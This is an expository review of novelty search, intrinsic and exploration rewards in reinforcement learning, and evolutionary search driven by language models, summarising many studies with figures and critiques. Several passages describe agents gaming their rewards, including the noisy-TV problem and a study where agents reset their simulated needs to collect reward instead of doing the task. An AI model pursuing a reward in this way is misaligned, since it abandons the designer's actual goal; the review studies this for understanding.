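Objective-based search can be slow even without a trap. Bossek and Sudholt discuss scores that always rise when zeros turn into ones and no ones turn into zeros. If the mutation rate is too high, many mutations flip bits in both directions, and a string's score can rise while its number of ones falls. For some of these scores, a search that keeps only its best string takes exponential time. An archive sorted by the number of ones still finishes within a time proportional to n² log n, because it keeps every string that sets a new record for the number of ones. The mutation rate matters as much as the score here, since a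 search that flips one bit at a time would solve all of these problems quickly.

All these proofs concern archives with fixed cells, and there seems to be no comparable running-time proof for novelty search itself. With fixed cells, one can measure progress by counting how many are full. In novelty search, a candidate's score changes whenever the population or the archive does, which makes progress much harder to track. Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse novelty search mathematically across several tasks, but they describe their analysis as idealised.

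### Sampling behaviours evenly

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, propose that novelty search eventually acts like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, though they give no limit on how long this takes. Such sampling would be useful because a program can normally only pick a genome and see what behaviour results, and random genomes may produce a few behaviours very often and others almost never.

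In the bit-string example, a random string is all ones once in 1,048,576 tries on average. A search that produced each number of ones equally often would hit that target once in 21 tries, about 50,000 times as often. This uniform-sampling model describes only the long run, so it leaves out the steps needed to reach the rare values in the first place. The earlier calculation of 4,100 steps includes them.

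This model explains how novelty search can find a goal without favoring it. It also suggests that novelty search will struggle when there are many features. Dividing each feature into ten ranges gives 100 cells for two features but ten billion for ten. With ten features, even uniform sampling would take ten billion tries on average to hit a particular cell, unless walls or physics make most cells unreachable.

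Doncieux and colleagues checked the model for consistency on a classical novelty search experiment. The check supports the model as a description of the search, but doesn't prove that novelty search samples evenly on every task.

### Evolvability

To sample behaviours evenly, a search needs parents that can produce offspring with many different behaviours. This capacity is called evolvability. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) argue that novelty search selects for evolvability without measuring it.

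One of their test problems shows what evolvability means. A genome is a pair of numbers between −5 and 5, and its behaviour is

−5 × sin(2πx₁/(11 − 1.8x₂))

The genomes (0, 5) and (0, −5) both have a behaviour of 0, but the first can produce more varied offspring. If a mutation raises x₁ by 0.5, the first genome's behaviour moves to −5, the end of the range, while the second's moves only to about −0.8.

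Doncieux and colleagues also tested simulated robots in the hard maze and a simulated arm that pushed a ball. They divided the possible endpoints into 2,500 cells. To measure evolvability, they created 5,000 extra offspring from each genome, kept these offspring out of the search, and recorded what share of the cells they reached and how evenly they spread across them. They compared two versions of novelty search with selection for fitness, random selection, and a reward for getting beyond the area already explored.

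Individual genomes from novelty search had more varied offspring than those from any of the other methods, and this continued long after the search had reached the limits of the behaviour space. Rewarding robots for getting beyond the explored area sometimes increased this variety at first, but then reduced it. Once robots had reached the edge, those whose offspring stayed there scored best.

Novelty search keeps its population moving because crowded areas lose their novelty, while areas explored earlier can become relatively novel again. Selection then favours parents whose offspring can cross from one area to another. In line with this, survivors under novelty search were younger and behaved less like their parents than survivors under the other methods did.

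Doncieux and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by interrupting novelty search, replacing the population with random genomes, and letting the search continue. Evolvability dropped sharply and then recovered. When they also froze the set of past behaviours used to calculate novelty, evolvability stayed low. Both conditions restarted from random populations, so this is good evidence that the changing reward matters.

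However, evolvability isn't quite as inevitable as the title suggests. Doncieux and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies, on two-legged walking and a maze with narrow corridors, found lower evolvability under novelty search than when selecting for fitness. They suggest that most mutations in those tasks may make the robot fall or crash, so no lineage can move between novel areas, and that larger populations might have helped. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

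They also assume that varied offspring will help a population adapt to a new task, but they don't set one. Too much variety could even be a disadvantage near a solution, where a parent needs offspring that are almost the same but slightly better. This may be one reason novelty search is poor at fine-tuning.

Novelty search might have its own version of deception. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (Gašperov and Đurasević, 2023) describes genomes whose offspring differ greatly from their parent but little from each other. For example, a robot might balance so delicately that any mutation makes it fall in the same direction. Its offspring could look novel at first but lead to nothing new after that. Gašperov and Đurasević suspect that such genomes mislead novelty search much as local peaks mislead fitness-based search.

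### Whether novelty search converges

Wiegand (2020) argues in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* that the archive of a novelty search can settle into an even spread of points, although individual candidates may keep changing. Covering the space evenly is then the objective of the search as a whole, though not of any individual candidate. Supporters of novelty search often call it divergent, meaning that it keeps spreading out instead of settling on an answer, but Wiegand argues that this description overlooks the behavior of the archive.

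Wiegand borrows two definitions from the theory of nearest neighbours. An archive is an ε-cover if every point in the space is less than ε from some archived point. It is an ε-packing if any two archived points are more than 2ε apart. An ε-net is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing, so it has no large gaps and few redundant points. For example, on a line from 0 to 10, archived points at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 form an ε-net for ε = 1.5, because every place on the line is within 1 of an archived point and neighbouring archived points are 2 apart.

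In Wiegand's experiments, each candidate was five unbounded numbers, and the program measured novelty by the distance between genomes, not behaviours. Wiegand tested seven combinations of parent and offspring numbers, with 50 runs each. In every combination, the archive stopped reaching new regions within 500 generations, although the program kept adding points inside the region it had already explored. A simpler version that drew its parents directly from the archive took longer to converge.

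These results show that convergence can happen, even in an unbounded space, but they are weak evidence about ordinary novelty search. Wiegand's program chose parents by comparing the offspring only with each other, whereas Lehman and Stanley's also compared them with the archive. Wiegand's program therefore did not directly reward offspring for leaving areas the population had already explored. Its mutations were also small. Their typical length was about 0.22, but a point could enter the archive only if its average distance from its three nearest neighbours was more than 0.45.

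Wiegand estimates packing as half the largest distance between archived points, but the definition requires the smallest. This may be a wording error. If it isn't, the estimate measures the archive's width instead of how tightly its points are packed, and the convergence test, which compares packing with cover, doesn't detect an ε-net.

Even so, Wiegand's conclusion fits Doncieux and colleagues' findings fairly well. An archive can come to cover the behaviour space evenly while the population keeps moving among the same areas. That is sufficient to find a fixed target if the coverage is fine enough, but there is little reason to expect the search to keep producing new kinds of behaviour indefinitely.

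## Reinforcement learning: rewards that differ from the designer's goal

Designers also routinely reward one thing to get another outside evolutionary search. A common example is training a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. Its designer usually wants accuracy, the share of examples it gets right. But most training methods use a gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in each weight, to decide how to adjust the weights. They can't use accuracy as the score because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it. If an adjustment raises the probability of the right answer to a yes-or-no question from 0.30 to 0.31, the classifier still answers wrongly.

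Designers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A common one is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. In the example, the log loss falls from 1.204 to 1.171, so the training method can detect the improvement.

Log loss, the substitute, and accuracy, the goal, can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier gives the right answer to each of three yes-or-no questions a probability of 0.51, while another gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40. The first gets all three right and the second only two, but the second has the lower average loss, 0.31 against 0.67. Designers can deal with this by training on the loss and using accuracy to choose among the finished classifiers, much as Lehman and Stanley used distance to pick the best walker. But log loss is much closer to the goal than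 novelty is. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so a classifier with a very low average loss can't be wrong often, whereas a robot whose behavior is very novel may be nowhere near the exit.

### Separating the designer's reward from the agent's

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Designers normally use the same reward to train the agent and to judge it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*) and Sorg, Singh and Lewis (*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, 2010) asked whether using the same reward for both is best.

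Let R_E be the designer's reward and R_I the reward that the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find

R_I* = arg max 𝔼[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when the agent learns from R_I, F(h) is the total or average of R_E over that history, 𝔼 is the average over chance events and environments, and the maximum runs over a set of candidate rewards. The set includes R_E itself, so by definition the best candidate never does worse than R_E. The claim that needs evidence is that it often does better.

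In one of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see a worm only when standing on its square, and it can't remember which corridors it has just checked. It learns a model of how one observation leads to the next and plans with no limit on how far ahead it looks, wrongly assuming that its current observation contains everything relevant.

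The designer's reward is 1 for eating and 0 otherwise. The best alternative that the researchers found was

R_I = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action at once earns nothing from the second term, while an action the bird has neglected for a long time earns almost 0.989.

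| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.086 |
| Acting at random | 60 |
| Rewarded for eating and for neglected actions | 745 |
| Able to keep track of where it has looked | 1,153 |

The bird that learned only from eating ate fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps. Its model predicted food where the bird had found it before, even though the next worm is never in the same place, and the bird got stuck. The second reward kept the bird moving systematically through the corridors, although it did not correct the model.

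Singh and colleagues also tested an agent that had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were all empty for the first half of its life. Of the roughly 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best one rated a half-open box above most other states in which the agent was hungry, so the agent had already learned to find and open boxes by the time food appeared.

The researchers built these environments to expose particular weaknesses, so they don't show how common the benefit is. But Sorg and colleagues got a similar result on Acrobot, a standard task in which an agent swings a two-part arm above a line. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail they tried except the coarsest.

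The designer's goal still determines which reward the agent gets. Trying thousands of rewards takes a lot of computation. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, a later paper by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, presents a method that improves the reward gradually while the agent is running.

### Why the advantage shrinks as the agent improves

If an agent always found the best policy for its reward, the designer could do no better than to reward the goal itself. A different reward can therefore help only if something stops the agent from finding the best policy for that goal.

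Sorg and colleagues tested this by letting the bird see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. In this grid, reaching the worm could require planning eight steps ahead. If the worm was beyond the bird's planning limit, every plan had a predicted reward of zero, so the bird chose at random.

With no planning, the choice of reward made no difference because both birds acted randomly. With one to seven steps of planning, rewarding neglected actions helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. With eight or more steps, the designer's reward was already optimal, so rewarding neglected actions had no benefit.

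The same reasoning applies to novelty search. On the Trap problem, a search that could check every string would have found the target using the ordinary score, so deception depends on how powerful the search is as well as on the score and the problem.

### Reward shaping

Extra rewards can also teach an agent the wrong thing. If a robot earns a point for each step towards the goal, it can collect points for ever by stepping back and forth. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of reward that avoids this, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), for instance minus its distance to the goal, and the agent receives

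r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

If the discount factor γ is close to 1, a robot that moves from five units away to two gains about 3 points, and loses them if it goes back. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. If the run ends, this requires the final state to have a potential of zero. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

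This guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Q-learning estimates the future reward for each action in each state, and Wiewiora showed that shaping has the same effect on it as starting with different estimates. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes this result and proves that in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, shaping leaves the average update unchanged and may make individual updates noisier.

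Singh and colleagues argue that shaping would not have been enough for the bird that couldn't see the worm, because that bird had to keep exploring for its whole life and the effect of shaping wears off. This seems right, but shaping could help a bird that sees the worm and plans only one step ahead, if the potential measured distance along the corridors. As in the maze, someone would have to know the route to write that potential.

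Gupta and colleagues propose a two-level compromise. An inner program trains the agent on a blend of the designer's reward and extra rewards. An outer program adjusts the blend to improve performance on the designer's reward alone. If an extra reward misleads the agent, the outer program can reduce its weight to zero.

Limiting an agent's total reward is not enough to keep it on task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies rewards for reducing an agent's simulated needs. The rewards add up to the need at the start minus the need at the end, so the agent can't collect an unlimited amount. But it can still collect them by taking an action that resets its needs instead of doing the task.

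### Paying an agent to explore

Some tasks give almost no reward to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player looks for keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms, random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). This problem differs from deception in the hard maze, where the score led the wrong way.

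One remedy is an exploration bonus. At each step t the agent learns from

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

where eₜ is the game's own reward and iₜ is a bonus for reaching something unfamiliar. The simplest bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the current state. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

Counting doesn't work for video games, because the exact same screen seldom appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with pseudo-counts. A statistical model gives the current screen a probability ρ, learns from the screen, and then gives it a higher probability ρ′. The pseudo-count n is the number that would explain this rise if the model were simply counting:

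ρ = n/N and ρ′ = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

For example, if the probability rises from 1/10 to 2/11, the screen is treated as having appeared once in ten observations. A screen that resembles earlier ones can have a positive pseudo-count even if it has never appeared.

Another kind of bonus rewards the agent for prediction errors. A network predicts what the agent will see after each action, and the bonus is the squared difference between the prediction and what the agent sees. Errors are usually larger in unfamiliar places and shrink as the network learns, so researchers often call this bonus "curiosity".

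*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced that prediction with a more artificial one. One network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network for the screens the agent encounters, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. As the agent encounters similar screens again, the learning network improves and the bonus shrinks. Salehi and colleagues later used the same kind of prediction to measure the novelty of robot behaviours.

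Novelty search scores a robot's whole attempt and uses that score in place of the designer's reward, whereas exploration bonuses are added to the designer's reward at every step.

### Results in video games

Burda and colleagues compared three rewards on six Atari games with sparse rewards. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Game | Game score only | With prediction-error bonus | With random network distillation | Average human |
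|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

Random network distillation clearly helped in three games and made little difference in the other three. In Montezuma's Revenge, its best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The prediction-error bonus did worse there than no bonus.

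Agents trained on the random-network bonus alone, without the game score, consistently found more than half the rooms. In one set of five runs, four reached a best score of 6,700. They scored points because reaching new rooms requires keys, and picking up a key earns points. But they didn't keep scoring well, because repeating the same actions soon stopped earning a bonus.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents whose only reward was prediction error in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the program summarised the screen. Random play is a weak baseline, and the agents did worse than it in a few games, including Ice Hockey. In a separate experiment, a curiosity-driven agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

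Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. Losing a life also sends the agent back to the start, which it can already predict, so staying alive earns a larger curiosity bonus. Both explanations are plausible, and they make the result less general, because people designed these games so that novelty and success go together.

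They also tested a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the end. Agents that learned only from that reward never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. This resembles the original novelty search result, but here the goal reward failed because it gave no signal until the agent arrived, rather than because it led the agent into a dead end.

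In the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, taking points early can keep the player out of the final room. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. Two locked doors guard the final room, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Agents trained with Burda and colleagues' novelty bonus rarely managed this. Saving a key offers nothing new at the time, and the bonus for reaching the final room comes much later.

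### Returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (2019) identifies two weaknesses in bonuses of this kind, detachment and derailment. In detachment, an agent leaves a promising area before exploring it fully. It has already used up the bonuses on the way there, so no reward leads it back. In derailment, the agent tries to return, but the random actions it takes to explore throw it off course.

Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of states and how to reach them. It repeatedly picks a stored state, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. It adds any sufficiently different states it finds to the archive. In a video game, the program can return by loading a saved position, which gives it a large advantage over an agent in the physical world.

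According to *First return, then explore* (2020), this approach solved every Atari game in which earlier algorithms had not outperformed humans. Its scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! were orders of magnitude higher than previous ones. The method also solved a simulated robotics task with very sparse rewards.

*Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) places Go-Explore in the same family as novelty search and some older robot path-planning methods. All of them store what they have tried, select something from it and vary it slightly. But novelty search uses its archive only to calculate scores, so it can't return to a candidate that has dropped out of the population, even if the candidate's behaviour is still in the archive. Go-Explore can return to what it has archived, and in this respect it is closer to MAP-Elites.

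Chenu and colleagues also compared novelty search with a method that picks a random target outcome and varies the stored policy whose outcome is closest to it. When small changes to a policy changed the outcome only slightly, this method explored better than novelty search. In the more usual case, where small changes can have large effects, the results depended heavily on which policies each method discarded.

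Since these results, researchers have also tried novelty bonuses on language models. Montezuma's Revenge is still used, but mainly to compare how fast methods learn. For example, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which mainly addresses a much older problem, Hou, An and Du (2025) reported that their agent was scoring meaningfully within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

### The noisy screen

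An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can earn more by watching a television showing random static than by exploring. It can never predict the next picture, so the bonus never shrinks. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. A coin that the agent can flip repeatedly would have the same effect.

Burda and colleagues built this trap by putting a television in their nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Agents learned much more slowly, although some still reached the goal consistently after enough training.

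The same problem occurred without a television in Burda and colleagues' version of Montezuma's Revenge, where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. The agent with the prediction-error bonus scored 400 because it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It did this because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary.

Researchers have tried several fixes:

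- **Ignoring what the agent can't control.** The program predicts only those features of the screen that help to identify the agent's last action. This filters out a television across the room, but not one that the agent can operate.
- **Random network distillation.** The fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the outcome of a coin flip becomes predictable once both sides are familiar. A stream of entirely new random pictures can still produce errors.
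- **Disagreement.** Several networks make the same prediction, and the bonus is the variance among them. With enough data they should all learn to predict the same average for random noise.
- **Subtracting the noise.** The program estimates how much of the error is unavoidable and removes that part.
- **Learning progress.** The bonus is the reduction in error since the last update of the model, not the error itself. (Some researchers also treat learning progress as a measure of interest.)

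Hou and colleagues reward learning progress. Their bonus is the expected logarithm of the previous model's error minus the logarithm of the current model's error. If the error falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the bonus is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it stays at 0.8, as it would with static, the bonus is zero.

They compared the fixes on a task in which a car moves through a valley. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of possible combinations of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

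| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, controllable features only | 91 | 13 |
| Random network distillation | 46 | 28 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33 | 13 |
| Disagreement | 91 | 61 |
| Learning progress | 77 | 67 |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but it covered less than disagreement when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version could be due to chance, because its results varied a lot between the five runs. Hou and colleagues still call exploration in the presence of noise an open problem.

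An agent may even do better if it is penalised for prediction errors. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the bird's grid contained a dark room where it couldn't tell two squares apart. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward they found penalised the bird for being in places where its model remained inaccurate. The bird then took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms. Whether to reward or penalise prediction errors therefore depends on whether the agent can learn from them.

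### When an agent maximises the bonus perfectly

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that several common exploration bonuses make an agent explore poorly even when it maximises them exactly, so better learning would not solve the whole problem.

Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. Play keeps the display on, showing a digit determined by the button the agent presses, in a random colour. The agent already knows these rules, so it learns nothing from the display, and it will hear the alarm in either mode. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative than play.

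An agent that perfectly maximises a count-based bonus over 64 or more steps always chooses play, because the display keeps producing a greater variety of observations. Bonuses for surprising observations and for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes later, lead to the same choice. Play earns these agents the most reward, so choosing it is not a failure to learn.

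An agent rewarded for information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about how the world works, chooses inspection as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If all future rewards count equally, the two modes tie, because a later alarm is very unlikely after a long enough silence anyway.

Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, rewarding the total information gained always ranks a strictly better explorer higher. These results concern perfect optimisation in small examples, so they don't show how often real agents go wrong. Information gain is also hard to use in practice. According to Hou and colleagues, estimating it requires the agent to track how likely each possible model of the environment is, which takes too much computation for tasks with images, such as Atari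 games.

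## Search with language models: does more novelty give better results?

Most of the evolutionary searches described so far change candidates at random and then select among the results. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, can make the changes instead. Lehman and Stanley helped introduce this idea in 2022. It alters the case for novelty because the model's training guides the changes.

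### A language model in place of random mutation

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe a typical system, which they built at the company Sakana AI. It evolves computer programs in a loop:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of programs that it has already scored. It splits the archive into "islands", which evolve mostly separately.
2. It gives a language model the parent's code and score, along with some of the best programs in the archive and a few random ones.
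3. The model edits the parent, rewrites it completely or combines it with another program.
4. A filter rejects the new program if it is nearly the same as an existing one.
5. The system runs the new program, scores it and stores the result for use in later prompts.

In one task, the programs had to place 26 circles in a square without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve tried 150 programs before it beat the arrangement found by AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google DeepMind. Lange and colleagues note that such systems typically need to try thousands.

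A random mutation is as likely to make a maze robot turn the wrong way as the right way. A language model receives the parent solutions and their scores, along with a prompt to improve on them. Its proposals also reflect the human-written code and text it was trained on, so the search wastes fewer tests on obvious failures.

This could make rewarding novelty either more or less useful. A model that keeps returning to familiar ideas may need such a reward to try others, but its informed guesses may already be better than anything the reward would produce.

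### Fifteen models on eight tasks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, compared 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop. They used two tasks of each of four kinds:

- finding a short round trip through 30 or 60 cities
- writing instructions that help another model to summarise dialogues or simplify text
- finding an equation that fits data from an oscillator
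- writing a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible

Each model ran twice on each task for 30 generations, always from the same starting population. This produced about 72,000 candidates. The program chose parents from the top fifth of the population, favouring higher scores, and dropped the lowest scorers when the population grew too large.

A candidate's novelty was its distance to the most similar earlier candidate, whereas Lehman and Stanley had averaged the distances to the 15 nearest. For round trips, the distance was the share of city-to-city links that two trips did not have in common. A 30-city trip that shared 27 of its 30 links with the most similar earlier trip therefore had a novelty of 0.1. For equations and packing rules, it was the distance between their outputs on a fixed set of inputs. For written instructions, it was the distance between their embeddings, which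 are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

Zhang and colleagues then tested which features of a run predicted its best final score, using averages for 119 model-task pairs. They counted any improvement on the best score so far as a "breakthrough".

| Predictor, used alone | Coefficient | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Novelty in the first generation | −0.04 | 0.2% |
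| Model's score without evolution | 0.32 | 10.3% |
| Rate of breakthroughs | 0.45 | 19.8% |

A coefficient of 0.45 means that pairs with a breakthrough rate one standard deviation above average finished with scores 0.45 standard deviations higher. Neither novelty coefficient was distinguishable from zero. Adding average novelty also didn't improve the prediction based on a model's score without evolution.

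The result for breakthroughs is less informative than it looks. All runs on a task started from the same population, so a run that beat its own record more often would tend to finish with a higher record.

A second, somewhat less circular measure is the local refinement rate, which is how often a new candidate beats the parents shown in its prompt. It also predicted the final score well, with a coefficient of 0.53 after accounting for the model's score without evolution and the size of its changes. Larger changes were associated with worse results, but this association disappeared once the analysis included the refinement rate. Larger changes therefore seem to have done worse mainly because they improved on the parents less often.

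Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of refinement experimentally. They paired models that scored about equally well without evolution but differed in how reliably they improved on parent solutions, then let the weaker refiner produce some of the offspring. Results on the 60-city trip and a packing task got worse as the weaker refiner's share of the offspring grew. The effect on summarisation was smaller and less consistent. This is better evidence than the correlations, although the researchers acknowledge that swapping models changes more than the refinement rate.

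Novelty was not always useless. In an analysis of 3,570 generations, novelty went with more breakthroughs when the candidates in a generation were close together. With every quantity in standard deviations, the estimated effect of novelty on breakthroughs in the same generation was

0.070 − 0.090 × s

where s is how widely the candidates were spread. At average spread the effect was 0.07. It rose to 0.16 when the spread was one standard deviation below average, and fell to −0.02 when it was one above. New ideas near good solutions seem to have helped a little, while new ideas in a population that was already scattered did not. These effects are small, and novelty alone did not predict breakthroughs in the next generation.

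All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the balance may be different for newer ones. Among these models, GPT-4o had the highest average score without evolution, 53.3 against 42.8 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but after evolution the Mistral model scored higher, 81.6 against 77.4.

### Do these results contradict the maze experiment?

Zhang and colleagues' results don't contradict the maze result, because their study measured how novel the candidates were but never rewarded novelty. A candidate with a poor score could not become a parent, even if its descendants might have scored well. In the maze, novelty search succeeded by keeping such candidates. A comparable test would run each language model twice, selecting once for score and once for novelty.

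High novelty may also have been a sign of failure. Two random trips through 60 cities share about two links on average, so their distance is about 0.97 out of 1. A model that ignored the parent trips and listed the cities in almost any order would therefore get an extremely high novelty score. Novelty was similarly easy to find in the maze without outer walls.

It is harder to tell whether the tasks were deceptive. In the hard maze, the robots guided by distance soon got stuck, but here the frequent small improvements suggest that the score was a useful guide, at least for a while. Breakthroughs did become rarer in later generations, and a run that stops improving may have reached either a trap or a solution that is hard to beat. I think most of the progress came from parts of the tasks that were not deceptive, but only a comparison with a search that rewards novelty could show whether this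 one later got trapped.

### Novelty as a filter or a second criterion

Designers of these systems usually give novelty a smaller role than Lehman and Stanley did. ShinkaEvolve's novelty filter compares each new program's embedding with those of the other programs on the same island. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, the system rejects the program or, in another version, asks a second language model whether the difference is meaningful.

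Lange and colleagues tested the filter on the circle problem, where it gave substantially better results than accepting every program. The second model added little. Every program below the threshold passes, so the filter doesn't reward a program for being very different. It probably helps by keeping near-copies from using up a limited number of tests.

ShinkaEvolve also considers novelty when it picks parents, but in a different sense. A program's weight is

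w = s × 1/(1 + N)

where s is between 0 and 1 and rises with the program's score, and N is the number of offspring it already has. A program with a median score (s = 0.5) and no offspring has a weight of 0.5. A much better program (s = 0.9) with four offspring has a weight of only 0.18. This rule did better than always picking the best program, which improved quickly and then stalled. Always starting again from the original program did worst. The rule favours neglected programs, which need not be unusual ones.

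*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Each agent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, while the underlying language model stays the same. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

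A version without the archive did worse, but this doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. That version always modified the latest working agent, even if an earlier one was better, so one bad change could hold back all later agents. A fairer comparison would have used a version that kept the archive and always picked the best agent.

The ancestry of the best agent is more suggestive. Two agents in that line scored below their parents but later led to better agents, as stepping stones would. Some of these differences may be noise, because the score of an agent that solves 40 per cent of tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points on a 60-task test.

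Later systems have not settled whether more novelty gives better results. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor and makes the same kind of comparison, against a version in which each new agent replaces the last. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This is close to Kistemaker and Whiteson's idea of judging a candidate by its prospects, and is meant to measure the value of a stepping stone directly instead of using novelty as a proxy.

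*SCOPE* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of novelty. Its system is for problems where checking a solution against the true objective takes a lot of resources. A language model writes substitute objectives, and an ordinary search algorithm uses them to look for solutions. The system judges each substitute by the true quality of the solutions it leads to, not by how closely its scores match the true ones.

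Two substitutes count as different if they rank a fixed set of sample solutions differently or use different features of the problem. The ranking part of the distance is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two rankings, so identical rankings are 0 apart and opposite rankings are 1 apart. The system then calculates novelty as novelty search does, but selects for it only among substitutes of adequate quality.

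Removing novelty made the results 2.5 to 6.3 per cent worse on two routing problems, each tested at two sizes. Removing the preference for high-quality parents made them 2.8 to 6.4 per cent worse. Novelty therefore helped, but it was one of several parts that mattered about equally.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared SCOPE with the same search algorithms following the true objective directly, on four routing problems at two sizes and with two language models. SCOPE found better solutions in eight of the 16 comparisons, although it checked only 64 solutions per problem against the true objective and the direct search checked 1,968. On one problem, its results were 12 to 15 per cent better. But SCOPE had already been run on training problems, and it could score any number of solutions with its substitutes for the true objective without adding to the 64 checks. Its advantage may come from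 this extra searching as much as from better guidance.

### Rewarding novelty when training a language model

Novelty can also be a reward while a language model is learning. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers a mathematics question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training method then calculates

A = (r − μ)/σ

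for each answer, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. Answers with a positive A become more likely. If three of six answers are correct, those three get 1 and the others get −1. If all six are correct, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

This kind of training often makes a model's answers more alike, so researchers measure both first-try accuracy and the share of questions with at least one correct answer in several tries. Suppose model A has an even chance of solving each of two questions, while model B always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50% accuracy on the first try. With 16 tries at each question, model A almost certainly solves both, while model B still solves only one.

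*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds a novelty bonus for correct answers only. The bonus is 1 minus the answer's similarity to the most similar other answer to the same question, including answers stored from earlier in training. It is added after the advantage, A, is calculated, so an unusual correct answer earns a reward even when the whole group is correct. On six mathematics tests, the bonus raised a small model's first-try accuracy from 47.1 to 51.1 per cent, and its success within 16 tries from 66.4 to 70.6 per cent. The full method, which also restarts hard questions from promising partial answers, improved a second model by only 1.0 points on the first try and 2.6 points within 16 tries.

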